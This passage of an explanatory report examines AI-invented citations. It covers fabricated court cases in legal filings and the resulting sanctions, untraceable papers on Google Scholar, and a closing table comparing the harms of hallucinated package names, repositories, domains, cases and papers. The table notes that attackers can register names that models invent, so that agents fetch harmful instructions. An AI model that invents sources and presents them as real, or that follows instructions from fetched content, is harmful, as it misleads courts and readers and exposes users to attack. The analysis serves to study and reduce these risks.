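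Courts are dealing with this more often. Charlotin's database grew from 979 decisions in late January 2026 to 1,455 by May, though some of the additions may be older decisions found later. The database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI output, so it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed.

People other than lawyers also cite invented cases. Of the 50 most recent decisions in the January version of the database, 30 involved people representing themselves, 18 involved lawyers and one involved a prosecutor. In the remaining decision, from the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, the AI user was a judge, and the database lists four invented cases. This is more serious because later readers may trust a case that a judge has cited. The judge's citation puts the false name in a genuine court record, although the opinion still does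 not exist.

Many of the 50 decisions ended with a warning, and the database lists a dollar penalty for only two. The larger penalty was in *Hodges v. Meridian Waste*, which a federal court in Florida decided together with another case on 16 January. A lawyer had cited two invented cases, so the court imposed $7,000 in costs and required the lawyer to speak to bar associations or law students about the experience. The costs resemble compensation for the work that false citations create, and the speaking requirement may warn other lawyers.

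Other courts have made the people who file documents do more of the checking. A federal court in Montana ordered a litigant to supply a paper copy of every source cited. A federal court in Georgia required a lawyer to attach a sworn statement to every future filing that they had personally checked all citations and quotations. These orders could also catch false quotations and misused cases, but they do not protect against the first false filing because courts impose them afterwards.

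Invented papers do not give an outsider control of the reader's computer either, but they can come to look real without an attacker's help. Zhao and colleagues found untraceable works listed on Google Scholar. Like registered package names, these works now turn up in a search, although the papers still do not exist.

Correcting the scholarly record also takes more work than removing a harmful package. A registry can withdraw the package in one place, although the owners of infected machines still have to clean them. An invented reference may already be in many papers at several publishers, and deleting its index entry would leave those copies in place.

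An invented reference can waste a reader's time even if no model ever repeats it, so lowering the rate of invention should reduce the harm fairly steadily. For packages, eliminating a few names that many models invent could prevent more harm than eliminating thousands of names invented only once.

| Invented name | Who is harmed | Whether an attacker can profit | How soon the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
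| Package that nobody has registered | The programmer, who loses a little time | Not unless the attacker registers it | At once if someone tries to install it |
| Package that an attacker has registered | The programmer, the employer and possibly users of the software | Yes, by stealing access keys or controlling the computer | Often only when someone detects the malware |
| Repository or skill that an attacker has registered | The person whose agent fetches it | Yes, if the agent follows harmful instructions; so far shown in researchers' tests | Possibly never, if the agent seems to work normally |
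| Web domain that an attacker has registered | People or agents that trust the site | Yes, by stealing passwords or payment details, or spreading malware | Often only after the theft or when a security company flags the site |
| Court case | Clients, opponents and courts | An outsider gains nothing directly, though the party citing it may gain if nobody checks | Often within weeks, if the opponent or court looks it up |
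| Paper | Readers and authors who rely on it | There is no direct equivalent of taking over a computer, though real authors named in it may gain false citations | Possibly years later, or never |
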